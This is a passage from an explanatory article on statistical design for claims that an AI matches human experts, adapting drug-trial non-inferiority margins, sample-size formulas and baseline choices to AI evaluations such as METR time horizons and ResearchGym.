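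The experts' rate is usually uncertain too. Fisher's exact test, the standard test for comparing two small groups, is unsuitable here because its null hypothesis is that the groups are equal. Researchers instead consider every pair of true rates that lie Δ apart, calculate how often each pair would produce a result at least as favourable to the AI, and take the highest figure as the p-value. For example, the AI and the experts might both solve five tasks out of five. If the experts' true rate were 100% and the AI's were 80%, this result would still occur 33% of the time, so the p-value for a 20-point margin is at least 0.33.

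Scores on shared tasks have an exact test as well. The researcher adds Δ to the gap on each task. If the true gaps were scattered symmetrically around −Δ, each adjusted gap would be as likely to be positive as negative, and n tasks would have 2ⁿ equally likely patterns of signs. The lowest possible p-value is therefore 1/2ⁿ. With five tasks, it is 1/32, or 3.1%, so no result could pass at the 2.5% level. At least six tasks are needed. A t-test on five tasks could pass, but it assumes that the gaps follow a normal distribution, which five gaps are too few to check.

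### How many attempts a study needs

To plan a study, researchers need the standard error that would give them a good chance of passing if the AI really did match the experts. Suppose d is zero. The study passes if d̂ exceeds −Δ + 1.96 × SE, and for that to happen 80% of the time, the threshold has to lie 0.84 standard errors below zero. Hence

Δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE = 2.80 × SE

With n attempts on each side and a standard deviation of σ for single attempts, SE is σ√(2/n). Substituting this and solving for n gives

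n = 2σ² × 2.80² / Δ²

For success rates, σ² is r(1 − r), which is 0.21 when both sides solve 70% of tasks. A margin of 10 points then requires 2 × 0.21 × 7.85/0.01, or about 330 independent attempts on each side. A margin of 20 points requires about 83. For continuous scores, a margin of half a standard deviation requires about 63. Because the margin is squared, halving it quadruples the number of attempts required.

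The formula assumes that the AI and the experts are exactly equal. If they aren't, Δ² becomes (Δ + d)², and σ² has to be averaged over the two sides. The FDA warns that a trial planned for a true difference of zero will be too small if the new drug is slightly worse. The effect is severe when the true shortfall uses up much of the margin:

| Experts solve 70%; 80% power | Attempts on each side |
|---|---|
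| Margin 10, AI also solves 70% | 330 |
| Margin 10, AI solves 75% | 139 |
| Margin 10, AI solves 65% | 1,374 |
| Margin 10, AI solves 70%, one-sided error of 5% | 260 |
| Equivalence within ±10, AI solves 70% | 442 |
| Margin 5, AI solves 70% | 1,319 |

A study with 20 attempts on each side is unlikely to show parity. If both sides truly solve 70% of tasks, it has about a 28% chance of passing a non-inferiority test with a margin of 20 points and a 10% chance with a margin of 10. This gives a developer who wants to show parity a reason to run a larger and more precise study, whereas a small sample was enough to make a finding of "no significant difference" likely.

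At the $1,200 that Chen and colleagues paid for a full eight-hour attempt, 330 expert attempts would cost nearly $400,000. AI attempts are usually cheaper, so a study could run thousands of them and recruit fewer experts. But even if the AI's success rate were known perfectly, a 10-point margin would still require 165 expert attempts, because the experts' success rate would remain uncertain.

Giving both sides the same tasks further reduces the number needed. For paired scores, the required number of tasks, n, is 7.85 times the variance of the score differences, divided by the square of the margin, Δ. If the differences have a standard deviation of 12 points and the margin is 5, n is 46, or about 48 after allowing for the t distribution. For paired success rates, the share of tasks on which one side succeeds and the other fails replaces the variance. If that share is 16%, a 10-point margin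 requires about 126 shared tasks, compared with 330 on each side when the tasks aren't shared.

These calculations depend on guesses about success rates and spread, which may be wrong. Regulators differ on what to do then. The FDA suggests monitoring the overall rate of outcomes, without looking at which treatment produced them, and enlarging the trial if necessary. The EMA draft warns that recalculating the sample size, even in this blinded way, can substantially raise the error rate in non-inferiority trials, and advises against it unless special methods keep the error under control. Adding tasks to an AI comparison until the interval clears −Δ would be worse, because each look at the results is another opportunity to pass by chance. Once a study has ended as planned, the power calculation is no longer needed, because the confidence interval shows how precise the study was.

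### An audit of language-model probabilities

Machine-learning researchers have begun to use these tests on the models themselves. Language models assign a probability to each possible next word or part of a word, but companies that sell access to models often reveal only the most likely options. *When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck*, an audit from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), tested whether the missing options affect calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

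The researchers fixed their margins in advance and used a paired bootstrap to obtain confidence intervals. This method draws questions at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and keeps the two results for each question together. It then recalculates the difference, and repeats both steps many times to see how much the difference varies. It is useful for measures like calibration error, which have no simple formula for the standard error.

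On four-option multiple-choice questions, the audit confirmed equivalence within a margin of 0.02 in calibration error. The largest difference across four setups was 0.00006. A mathematical argument also supported equivalence, because the change in confidence cannot exceed a limit set by the probability of the answer options left out. Sneiderman (2026), in *What Your LLM API Isn't Telling You About Token Probabilities*, described what appears to be the same experiment. He cut the lists of probabilities from about 99,000 entries down to as few as one and found that five were enough for multiple-choice questions. All four models passed the equivalence test with p < 0.001.

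The audit also compared three other pairs of conditions on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The measure was the Brier score, the average squared gap between a predicted probability and the outcome, and the margin was 0.015. All three comparisons were inconclusive. In one, the researchers changed the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The interval for that comparison excluded zero, so the change made a difference, but the difference could have been larger or smaller than the margin.

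The sample-size formula helps explain why 198 questions were too few. With that many questions and a 5% error rate for each one-sided test, two conditions that were truly equal on average would have at least an 80% chance of being shown equivalent at this margin only if the standard deviation of the difference between their scores on a question were below about 0.07. Halving the width of the intervals would take about 800 questions, four times as many as GPQA Diamond contains.

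## How to choose the margin

The result of a non-inferiority test depends on the margin as much as on the data. Drug regulators have long experience setting margins. The FDA sets them in two steps, which produce two numbers called M1 and M2.

M1 is the established drug's full benefit over a placebo. Non-inferiority trials seldom include a placebo group, so investigators estimate M1 from earlier trials that did. They usually take the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval instead of the average, in case the earlier trials overstated the benefit. If the new drug falls short of the established one by less than M1, some of the benefit must remain, so the new drug works better than a placebo.

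M2 is the largest acceptable loss of that benefit. Choosing it is a clinical judgement, and the FDA expects a stricter M2 when a failed treatment means death or other irreversible harm. M2 can never be larger than M1, even if doctors would tolerate a bigger loss, because a drug that passed at such a margin might have no effect.

The FDA illustrates the method with the clot-dissolving drug reteplase. Pooled trials of an older drug, streptokinase, showed that it lowered the death rate after a heart attack by 2.6 percentage points. The lower confidence limit was 2.1 points, which became M1. On clinical grounds, a new drug had to keep at least half of that benefit, so M2 was 1.05 points. Reteplase was approved after a trial ruled out a 1.05-point rise in the death rate.

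The two steps follow a principle in ICH E9 and its companion guideline on choosing a control group, ICH E10. Koobs and Koning quote the guidelines as basing the margin on "both statistical reasoning and clinical judgement", which correspond to M1 and M2 respectively.

M1 also depends on the assumption that the established drug still works as well as it did in the old trials. This became doubtful for streptokinase. As general care improved, fewer patients in the placebo groups died, so the same percentage reduction in deaths saved fewer lives, and 2.1 points would have been too generous for later trials. The FDA therefore used ratios of death rates for later drugs. A human baseline in AI research can go out of date in the same way, because researchers with better software or AI help will improve a piece of code by a different amount than their predecessors did.

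### One result, three verdicts

Suppose researchers are given a working but mediocre training program to improve, and earlier studies found that experts raise its score by 0.60 points on average, with a 95% interval from 0.40 to 0.80. The starting code serves as the placebo, because it is what remains if nobody does any work. M1 is then 0.40, the lower end of the interval, and keeping half of it gives an M2 of 0.20.

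In a new study, the AI and a group of experts attempt the same tasks. The AI's improvement is 0.18 points smaller than the experts', and the 95% interval for d runs from −0.30 to −0.06.

| Margin | Reason for choosing it | Where the interval lies | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Only a trivial gap counts as matching | Entirely below −0.05 | The AI is worse by more than the margin |
| 0.20 | M2, half of the experts' assured gain | On both sides of −0.20 | Inconclusive |
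| 0.40 | M1, all of the experts' assured gain | Entirely above −0.40 | The AI is non-inferior |

A critic could claim that the AI falls short of the experts and a developer could claim that it matches them, both using valid tests of the same data. But the developer's test shows only that the AI improves the starting code, perhaps by as little as 0.10 points, which is much less than "matches" implies. A margin of 0.05 is closer to what most people mean by matching, but it would require 16 times as many tasks as a margin of 0.20 to give an AI as good as the experts the same chance of passing.

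The FDA's method is deliberately conservative because it combines the worst plausible value for the old drug with the worst plausible value for the new one. The synthesis method instead adds the two estimates and then combines their sampling errors. In the example, the AI's estimated gain over the starting code is 0.60 − 0.18 = 0.42 points. The synthesis method subtracts √(0.20² + 0.12²), or 0.23, which gives a lower limit of 0.19 instead of 0.10. The FDA prefers the fixed margin for M1 but accepts synthesis for M2. The developer's claim would still fail at M2 under synthesis. Half of the experts' average gain is 0.30, and the AI's estimated gain exceeds that by 0.30 − 0.18 = 0.12 points, which is less than the margin of error of √(0.12² + 0.10²), or 0.16.

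AI evaluators can often avoid this indirect reasoning. The EMA considers a trial that includes the new drug, the established drug and a placebo to be scientifically ideal. A placebo may be unethical in a drug trial, but the AI equivalent is the starting code, which anyone can run with almost no extra work. Evaluators can then measure directly whether the AI improves on that code. M1 becomes an upper limit on the margin, and the harder question is how large a shortfall within that limit still counts as matching the experts.

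### Why half?

For heart drugs, the FDA usually uses a margin of half of M1, partly because showing that a drug keeps 60% or more of the benefit would require impractically large trials. For antibiotics, which tend to have large effects, margins of 10 to 15 percentage points are common.

Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes* reports that drug companies complained that the 2010 draft defined M2 "vaguely" and "subjectively", but the FDA offered no new definition in the final version. EFSPI, a European federation of statisticians in the drug industry, proposed dropping M2 altogether. It argued that a drug that beats a placebo is effective, and that the main analysis should not also judge how the drug compares with a rival. That is reasonable for drug approval, where the question is whether a treatment works, but it doesn't help a developer who claims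 parity, because an AI can improve on the starting code without matching expert researchers.

The EMA's draft guideline, open for comment from November 2025 to May 2026, treats the two questions separately. To show that a drug works at all, a company may choose a margin that preserves a fraction of the established drug's benefit, 60% in the EMA's example. To show that the drug is nearly as good as the established one, the company must also explain what the loss would mean for patients. If the established drug has a very large effect, losing half of it may be unacceptable. If no feasible trial could rule out a loss that matters, the EMA wants the company to say so rather than choose a wider margin that a trial could meet.

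The EMA's position suits AI comparisons better than the FDA's convention. Few people would say that an AI matches the experts if it achieved half of their improvement, and evaluators have a reason to prefer wide margins because expert time is expensive. The shortfalls that wide margins allow can also add up across successive systems. If one AI falls short of the experts by just under 0.20 points and its successor falls short of the first AI by just under 0.20, both could pass their tests while the successor trails the experts by nearly all of M1. Developers should therefore compare each new system with experts and not only with the previous system.

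### Half of what?

"Half the benefit" depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose experts cut the running time of a training script from 100 minutes to 25. Saving half as many minutes would bring the time down to 62.5. Measured by speed, the experts made the script four times as fast, and half of that gain is a script 2.5 times as fast, which takes 40 minutes. Measured in doublings of speed, the experts achieved two, and half of that is one doubling, which takes 50 minutes. An AI that reached 55 minutes would have kept more than half of the benefit by the first measure and less than half by the other two.

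The same choice arises with drugs. In six trials, the anticoagulant warfarin cut strokes and similar events to 36% of the rate with a placebo, or to 53% at the cautious end of the confidence interval. By the cautious figure, going without warfarin would multiply the rate by about 1.9, which was M1. The FDA halved this effect on a logarithmic scale and got an M2 of 1.38. Halving the extra risk directly would have given 1.45. The new drug, ximelagatran, would have failed with either margin, because its confidence interval extended to 2.12, which is above even M1. For the clot-dissolving drug tenecteplase, the FDA halved the risk reduction directly.

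Benchmark points may lack the fixed meaning that minutes and strokes have. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that scores can usually show which of two systems is better but not by how much. Perhaps only the last fraction of a percent counts when controlling an aircraft, while any success rate above zero might be transformative when making scientific breakthroughs. Statistical models can convert scores into a scale of capability, but the distances on that scale depend on the curve the modeller assumed. With the common logistic curve, a rise from 50% to 55% is 0.20 units and a rise from 90% to 95% is 0.75, so a margin of 5 points would be almost four times as lenient near the top of the test as near the middle.

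If Lewis is right, the score alone cannot justify a margin. Evaluators need some outside reason for regarding a gap as small.

### The spread among experts

Differences among the experts are one possible reason for a margin. If qualified researchers' scores typically vary by 0.15 points and an employer would happily hire any of them, an AI that scores 0.15 points below their average might seem to belong to the group.

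A margin of one standard deviation of the experts' scores makes parity easier to claim when those scores vary more. In the WordPolo study, three people solved 48%, 72% and 100% of the puzzles, for an average of 73% and a standard deviation of 26 points. With that margin, a system with a true solve rate of 48%, the same as the weakest of the three, would count as matching humans. Recruiting a few poorly qualified "experts" would both lower the average and widen the margin. Careless grading would widen it too, because the observed spread includes measurement error. If the experts' scores were very similar, the margin could be too small for any affordable study to demonstrate parity.

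The comparison with hiring is also misleading. An employer who hires at random from the group will sometimes get a weak researcher and sometimes a strong one, but an AI that is 0.15 points worse on average stays that much worse however often the employer uses it. The spread is still useful for describing where the AI's average would rank among the experts, which requires no margin.

### Differences that matter in use

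A better basis for the margin is the smallest difference that would change how somebody uses the result. Doctors have a similar concept, the minimal clinically important difference, and the EMA expects any loss treated as irrelevant to be smaller than this. It advises companies to relate the margin to outcomes that matter to patients, look for earlier trials in which doctors judged a gap of known size unimportant, and consult experts or patient representatives when such evidence is scarce.

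Before the main study, AI evaluators could similarly show researchers pairs of anonymous solutions whose scores differ by known amounts, and ask whether they would use one and discard the other. If researchers began to say yes at a gap of about 0.10 points, the margin should be smaller than 0.10.

Evidence from ordinary technical work suggests that scores are a poor substitute for this exercise. In March 2026, METR reported that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code changes that had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, including the two models at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities. An AI could therefore match the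 experts' score and still produce unacceptable work.

The drawback of basing the margin on usefulness is that different users need different margins. A company that wants cheaper training runs may not notice a 5% difference in speed, but the same difference could decide a competition. For a safety threshold, the consequences of error are different. Anyone who claims parity on this basis should specify the intended users.

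### A discount for lower cost

AI attempts usually cost much less than expert ones, which could justify a wider margin. The alternative annotator test, a method for deciding whether a language model can replace human labellers, widens the margin for this reason. The FDA likewise allows a wider M2 for a drug with fewer side effects or some other important advantage. Under the EMA draft, companies cannot widen the margin for advantages they only expect. They should test those advantages separately, and regulators then weigh everything at the end.

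The EMA's approach keeps quality separate from price. Suppose a developer would accept a shortfall of 0.20 points from an AI that costs half as much as an expert, and 0.35 points from one that costs a tenth as much. In the earlier example, where the interval extended down to −0.30, cutting the AI's price from half to a tenth of the expert's would turn an inconclusive result into a successful parity claim, even though the AI's research was the same. "Worth buying" would be a more accurate description of such a system than "as good as the experts".

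Evaluators who care about cost can account for it in the study design rather than in the margin. They could give each side the same budget per task, and let the AI spend its budget on many attempts and submit the one it considers best. The scores would then show how well each side performs for the same money.

### Expert hours needed to close the gap

A shortfall can also be expressed in time. Suppose experts improve the starting code by 0.27 points after two hours, 0.42 after four, 0.53 after six and 0.60 after eight. An AI that gains 0.42 points matches what the experts achieve in four hours, so it falls four hours short of their eight-hour result. Hours of expert work are easier to interpret than benchmark points because they are familiar and have a price.

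METR made this kind of conversion in its November 2026 pilot study on speeding up a fine-tuning script. It randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours of active work to reach the performance that the Opus 4.6 group reached after eight hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The gap between the groups was therefore worth about 3.6 hours of work with Fable 5.

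The pilot compared two AI models, each with a human in charge, so it is not evidence about whether AI alone matches unaided experts. It also used a single task, and the speed-up might be quite different on another. But its design would work for parity claims if one group were experts and the other were AI systems working alone.

Hours are not a perfectly stable unit either. In the invented example, two hours of work raise an expert's score by 0.27 points at the start of the day and by 0.07 at the end. Once experts stop improving, closing even a tiny gap could take them any number of hours. They may also need a different amount of time to bring the AI's work up to standard than to reach its score from scratch, because they would first have to understand that work. If a developer claims that the AI saves expert time, evaluators should give its work to experts and measure how long they take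 to finish it.

Unaided work is also becoming harder to measure. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe a METR experiment in which a growing number of programmers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. The researchers think this led them to underestimate how much AI speeds up programming, presumably because the programmers who stayed were the ones AI helped least. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who took part. Time records were unreliable for programmers who ran several AI agents at once.

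Usefulness is the best of these bases for justifying a margin, and hours are often the clearest unit for stating it. For example, a research manager could accept or reject a margin of "one hour of expert repair work" before seeing any results.

### Margins chosen after the data

Having so many ways to justify a margin makes it even easier to defend one chosen after seeing the results. In the example with the interval from −0.30 to −0.06, a developer might cite the spread among experts to propose a margin of 0.35, while a critic might argue that a difference of 0.05 points matters in practice.

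The interval is still valid, so it is still good evidence that the AI is worse by less than 0.35 points. But nobody decided beforehand that a loss of 0.35 points was tolerable, so the result gives no independent reason to say the AI matches the experts.

The EMA strongly discourages any later change to the margin, because a company can hardly prove that the data did not influence it. The FDA may accept a near miss on M2, because M2 is a matter of judgement. For example, it may accept a result showing that a drug keeps 48% of the established drug's benefit when the company planned to show 50%. The FDA is much stricter about M1. Investigators may also have to make M1 smaller after the trial, for instance if they enrolled more of the kind of patients whom the established drug helps less. This gives the company no advantage, because a smaller M1 makes the test harder to pass.

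Registering the study publicly in advance removes much of the temptation, provided that the registration fixes the scale, the group of experts, the error rate and the earlier studies behind M1 as well as the margin. The FDA warns that leaving out a trial in which the established drug showed no effect can make M1 too large. Dropping the experts who barely improved the code would do the same. Registration offers less protection if a developer has already run a similar model on the same tasks and can guess the result. In that case an outside evaluator should choose the margin or supply new tasks.

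When there is no agreed margin, researchers can follow Koobs and Koning and report the smallest one that the data support, which is 0.30 in the example. The statistician Wilfred Westlake effectively suggested this for drug trials in 1976, but later authors treated such figures as informal descriptions. Koobs and Koning argue for taking them more seriously because they limit the losses of anyone who acts on them. If every 0.10 points of shortfall would cost a company $10,000, then a bound of 0.30 means the company can be 97.5% confident that using the AI would cost it no more than $30,000. A pass at a margin of 0.40 would only limit the cost to $40,000, and the inconclusive result at 0.20 would not limit it at all.

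A test at a fixed margin is enough if the loss depends only on whether the true shortfall exceeds the margin, as with a contract that pays nothing below a stated score. Koobs and Koning suspect that such cases are rare, because people facing them would not find the margin so hard to choose.

Koobs and Koning produce a curve of bounds so that readers can choose the confidence level afterwards. They use e-values, a measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true, so an e-value of 40 or more can then occur at most 1 time in 40 (2.5%). The researcher calculates an e-value for every margin, as evidence against a shortfall at least that large. The smallest margin with an e-value of at least 40 is the bound for a 2.5% error rate, the smallest with at least 20 is the bound for 5%, and so on.

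This freedom widens the bounds. In a simple version, the e-value measures how much better the data fit equal performance than a shortfall of exactly Δ. If the AI and the experts had tied in the example, the smallest margin at the 2.5% level would grow from 0.12 to 0.17. With the observed shortfall of 0.18, it would grow from 0.30 to 0.43, which is larger than M1.

E-values make small studies easy to combine, which could be valuable when each study can include only a few tasks. Researchers can multiply the e-values from independent studies. If one study yields an e-value of 8 against the hypothesis that the AI falls short by 0.20 or more, and another yields 5, the product is 40. Together the two studies support parity at the 2.5% level, although neither does alone. If the e-values come from several analyses of the same data, researchers must average them instead, using weights fixed beforehand.

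## Which experts, which tasks, and what counts as an independent observation

A margin limits how far an AI may fall short of "the experts", but that phrase can refer to several different scores. Suppose five experts attempt the same tasks and average 40, 50, 55, 65 and 90 points. Their mean is 60, their median is 55 and the best of them scores 90. An AI that averages 57 is 3 points below the mean, 2 points above the median and 33 points below the best. Ignoring chance, an AI held to a 5-point margin would match the experts' mean and median but not the best expert's score.

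The experts' mean score suits an employer who hires at random and cares about total output. The median is less sensitive to one exceptional person. The best expert may matter most in research, where a few people often make much of the progress, but the top score tends to rise with the number of people the study recruits. If experts' scores are normally distributed, the best of three averages 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 25 averages 1.97.

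Unlike the best score in a group, a percentile doesn't tend to rise with the size of the group. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose reporting the percentage of a human sample that an AI outscores. The highest level they describe is the 99th percentile, and they note that the uncertainty around a sample's maximum is hard to quantify. But showing that an AI reaches a high percentile requires many people. If an AI outscores all three experts in a study, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that it would outscore at least 37% of such experts. Outscoring all of 24 experts raises that figure to 88%, and reaching 99% requires outscoring all of about 300.

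A study can also compare the AI with the best human attempt on each task, as *TasteVal* did. Different people may do best on different tasks, so this baseline can be higher than any individual's average.

Many experts now work with AI, so experts with AI tools are another possible baseline. If they average 75 on these tasks, an AI that scores 57 alone would be a poor replacement for them, even though it matches experts who work without AI tools. Experts without AI tools are the more useful baseline for judging what the AI can do by itself.

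Familiarity with a project is part of expertise. The people METR hires and times on its tasks are skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares them to new hires or freelancers, because they know much less about each task than someone doing similar work in their own job. An AI that matches them may still be well behind a researcher who has spent a year on the project.

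METR's human testers sometimes fail, so their success rate is another possible standard. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* looks for the longest tasks on which a model is more reliable than the testers. By that measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's usual 50% horizon over the same period. The definition of human level can therefore change how fast progress appears to be, as well as whether a particular model qualifies.

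The same people can provide very different baselines under different test conditions. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested people on 960 questions about images. Participants saw each image either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and read the question either only after the image or both before and after it. Their accuracy ranged from 67% with a brief glimpse and no advance question to 81% with unlimited time and the question in advance. Thirteen of 20 AI models beat the 67% baseline, but only six beat the 81% baseline. Time limits and access to tools could similarly affect how well experts in machine learning perform.

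For claims about general intelligence, Burnell and colleagues suggest a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to extrapolate from test-takers to the world's population. Neither baseline would be useful for machine-learning research, because most adults could not attempt the tasks. A parity claim about researchers has to specify their field, experience, time and tools.

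### Matching on average and matching on each task

Drug regulators have also had to think about averages. Trials of generic drugs usually test average bioequivalence, which may be enough for a doctor choosing a drug for a new patient. But a patient already stable on the original needs the generic to behave similarly in their own body, which statisticians call individual bioequivalence.

With tasks in the place of patients, let dᵢ be the true gap between the AI and the experts on task i, and let σ_T be the standard deviation of these gaps across tasks. Then

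average of dᵢ² = d² + σ_T²

A test of average performance limits only d. For the AI to match the experts task by task, σ_T must also be small. Suppose d is zero, σ_T is 0.30 and the margin is 0.20. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, the AI will trail by more than the margin on about a quarter of tasks and lead by more than the margin on another quarter.

Real models are uneven in this way. METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. People with a 50% chance of success on every task would have a similar average but a very different pattern. In the study by Kang and colleagues, each model correctly answered 32 to 71 questions that most people got wrong even when they had unlimited time and knew the question in advance.

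Unevenness matters more when users need high reliability. METR's 80% horizons are the task lengths at which AI models succeed four times out of five. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates that these horizons are roughly ten times too long. METR's statistical model describes a task of typical difficulty for its length, but the hard tasks at each length lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it.

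Average parity is enough for an organisation that will use the AI on many varied tasks and can tolerate some failures. It isn't enough if failure on one kind of task would be very damaging. A manager who knew which tasks suited the AI could also give it those and leave the rest to experts, and the combination would do better than either alone. Evaluators should therefore estimate the share of tasks on which the AI falls short by more than the margin. They need repeated attempts at each task, because luck in single attempts makes the gaps between the AI and experts look more varied than they are.

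### The best of several runs

An AI's results can also vary widely when it repeats a task. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) took five papers that leading conferences had singled out in 2025, removed each paper's new method from its code, and asked an AI agent to invent a method of its own. The main agent ran on GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken, and attempted each task three times.

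One task was to teach a model new categories without making it forget the old ones. The agent's accuracy over three runs averaged 30.75%, with a standard deviation of 37.39 points. Its best run reached 80.42%, so the other two averaged about 6%.

The paper's own method scored 88.01%, and the agent's best run achieved 91% of that score. But the code the agent received already contained a method that scored 86.75%, so even its best run was worse than leaving the code alone. Across the five tasks, only one of the 15 runs beat the method supplied. That run, on a different task, also beat the paper's own result by a wide margin, which shows that the agent could sometimes do research at this level, but not that it usually did.

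"Best of k" scores rise with the number of runs, even when the AI stays the same. If each run has a probability p of success, the chance that at least one of k independent runs succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose the AI and the experts each succeed in 30% of attempts. They are equally good, but if the AI gets five attempts and the experts get one, the AI's success rate will appear to be 83%.

Reporting the maximum can still be worthwhile. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. They expect the mean and the maximum to be the most informative scores in most cases, because a single dangerous answer could do serious harm. In their invented examples, experts average 62%, and a model averages only 47.3% but exceeds the expert average in its best run, at 68.8%.

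A fair comparison sets the AI's mean against the experts' mean, or the AI's best against the experts' best with equal budgets. Evaluators have to decide whether to equalize money, time or the number of attempts. ResearchGym's agent had a language model budget of $10 per run, so the $1,200 that Chen and colleagues paid for a full expert attempt would cover 120 runs, not counting the cost of the computers. If the number of attempts were equal, the agent would get one run for each expert attempt. Money is the natural unit for a claim about cost, and elapsed time for a claim about speed.

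If researchers use the final scores to pick the AI's best run, they give the AI help that the expert did not have. An expert with eight hours may try several ideas but has to choose one to submit without knowing its final score.

### How much a repeated run is worth

Repeated runs of an AI on the same task tend to give the same result, so a confidence interval that treats hundreds of such runs as independent will be too narrow. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) examined METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures. The figure would have been about 60% if task length and the choice of system had fully determined the chance of success. Similarly, ResearchGym's agents used the same basic approach in all of more than 20 runs on the task about learning new categories.

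Suppose a study has T tasks and E experts, each expert attempts every task once, and the AI attempts every task R times. The variance of the observed difference is then

Var(d̂) = σ_T²/T + σ_E²/E + σ_H²/(T × E) + σ_R²/(T × R)

Here σ_T is again the spread of the true gap across tasks, σ_E is the spread of the experts' overall ability, σ_H is the remaining variation in individual expert attempts, and σ_R is the variation between AI runs on the same task. R appears only in the last term, so extra runs reduce only that term.

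Suppose there are 8 tasks, σ_T is 0.30, σ_R is 0.20, and the researchers know the human baseline exactly, which removes the two middle terms. With three runs per task, the standard error is

√(0.30²/8 + 0.20²/24) = 0.114

For eight tasks, the t distribution gives a multiplier of 2.36, so the 95% interval extends 0.27 on either side of d̂. With 100 runs per task, the standard error falls to 0.106 and the half-width to 0.25, and no number of additional runs would make the interval noticeably narrower.

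| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | 95% half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 3 | 24 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 100 | 800 | 0.25 |
| 24 | 1 | 24 | 0.15 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.10 |

Twenty-four runs on different tasks are much more informative than 800 runs on eight tasks. In this example, the correlation between two runs on the same task is σ_T²/(σ_T² + σ_R²), or 0.69. The number of independent runs that would give the same precision is

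T × R / (1 + (R − 1) × 0.69)

so the 800 runs are worth only about 12 independent ones.

An analyst who treated all 800 runs as independent would get a half-width of 0.025, a tenth of the correct figure. If the AI's observed shortfall were 0.05 and the margin were 0.10, the incorrect interval would run from −0.075 to −0.025 and appear to prove parity. The correct interval, from −0.30 to +0.20, is inconclusive. Analysts can avoid this mistake by averaging the runs on each task and then analysing the eight averages.

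Tasks can also be related to each other. METR (2026) described its collection as about 230 tasks, typically with eight runs each, or roughly 1,800 attempts per model. The tasks belong to only about 80 families of up to 20 similar tasks each, so Nguyen and Fithian calculated their confidence intervals with the family as the independent unit. Similarly, ResearchGym's 39 sub-tasks come from only five papers.

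Repeated runs help more when a claim concerns only the tasks in the study. The σ_T²/T term then disappears, and 100 runs on each of eight tasks would give a half-width of about 0.014. That would be the right analysis for a company that wants the AI to do those eight jobs repeatedly. It would not support the claim that the AI matches expert researchers, because that claim covers tasks outside the study.

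The same applies to experts. If σ_E is 0.15 and a study has three experts, sampling them contributes 0.15/√3, or 0.087, to the standard error. Adding tasks or AI runs does not reduce this, although researchers could ignore it if they only wanted to compare the AI with those three.

### Spending a fixed budget

Suppose an evaluator has $50,000, each expert attempt costs $1,200 and each AI run costs $100. A different expert makes each attempt, and expert scores on the same task have a standard deviation of 0.20, which includes differences in skill between experts. σ_T and σ_R are still 0.30 and 0.20.

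| Tasks | Expert attempts per task | AI runs per task | Cost | 95% half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 1 | 3 | $49,500 | 0.13 |
| 18 | 2 | 3 | $48,600 | 0.17 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 | $44,100 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 1 | 100 | $44,800 | 0.57 |

For estimating the average difference, the best plan is usually to use as many tasks as possible and spread them across many experts. The most efficient number of AI runs per task is roughly

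R = (σ_R/σ) × √(C/c)

where C is the cost of a task before any AI runs, c is the cost of one run, and σ is the spread of the gaps between tasks, including the noise from the expert attempts. With one expert attempt per task, σ is √(0.30² + 0.20²), or 0.36, so the formula recommends about two runs per task. If a run cost only $10, it would recommend about six.

These plans assume that creating a task costs nothing, which is rarely true. Garikaparthi and colleagues started with 1,387 papers, used automatic filters to cut them to 90, and chose five by hand. They then had to clean each paper's code and check that it still reproduced the published results. If each task cost $5,000 to build and each AI run cost $100, the formula would give about four AI runs per task, and one or two expert attempts per task would still be enough.

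A study of the median expert, the best expert or the spread among experts needs several people to attempt the same tasks. Otherwise, researchers can't tell whether someone scored well because of skill or an easy task.

In all these plans, the AI and the experts do the same tasks. If they did different tasks, and scores on each side varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.50, each side would need about 44 tasks to match the precision of eight shared ones. Sharing tasks does not remove σ_T, which comes from tasks that are unusually hard or easy for the AI compared with the experts.

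The format also has to be the same. Kang and colleagues first reduced every question to two possible answers. When they restored the original options on a subset of questions, human accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points and model accuracy by 18 to 26.

### Errors in the human times

METR's time horizons show how much uncertainty can come from human baselines. Typically about four people attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid times and used an expert's estimate instead. Cotra notes that this is more common for long tasks, which matter most for the newest models.

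In November 2026, ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in these times and found a widening of only 14%. It was probably this small because separate errors on many tasks partly cancel out, as with the terms divided by T in the variance formula.

An error that affects every task in the same direction does not cancel out. If METR's testers were all faster or slower than typical experts, by as much as individuals differ from each other, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. A 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

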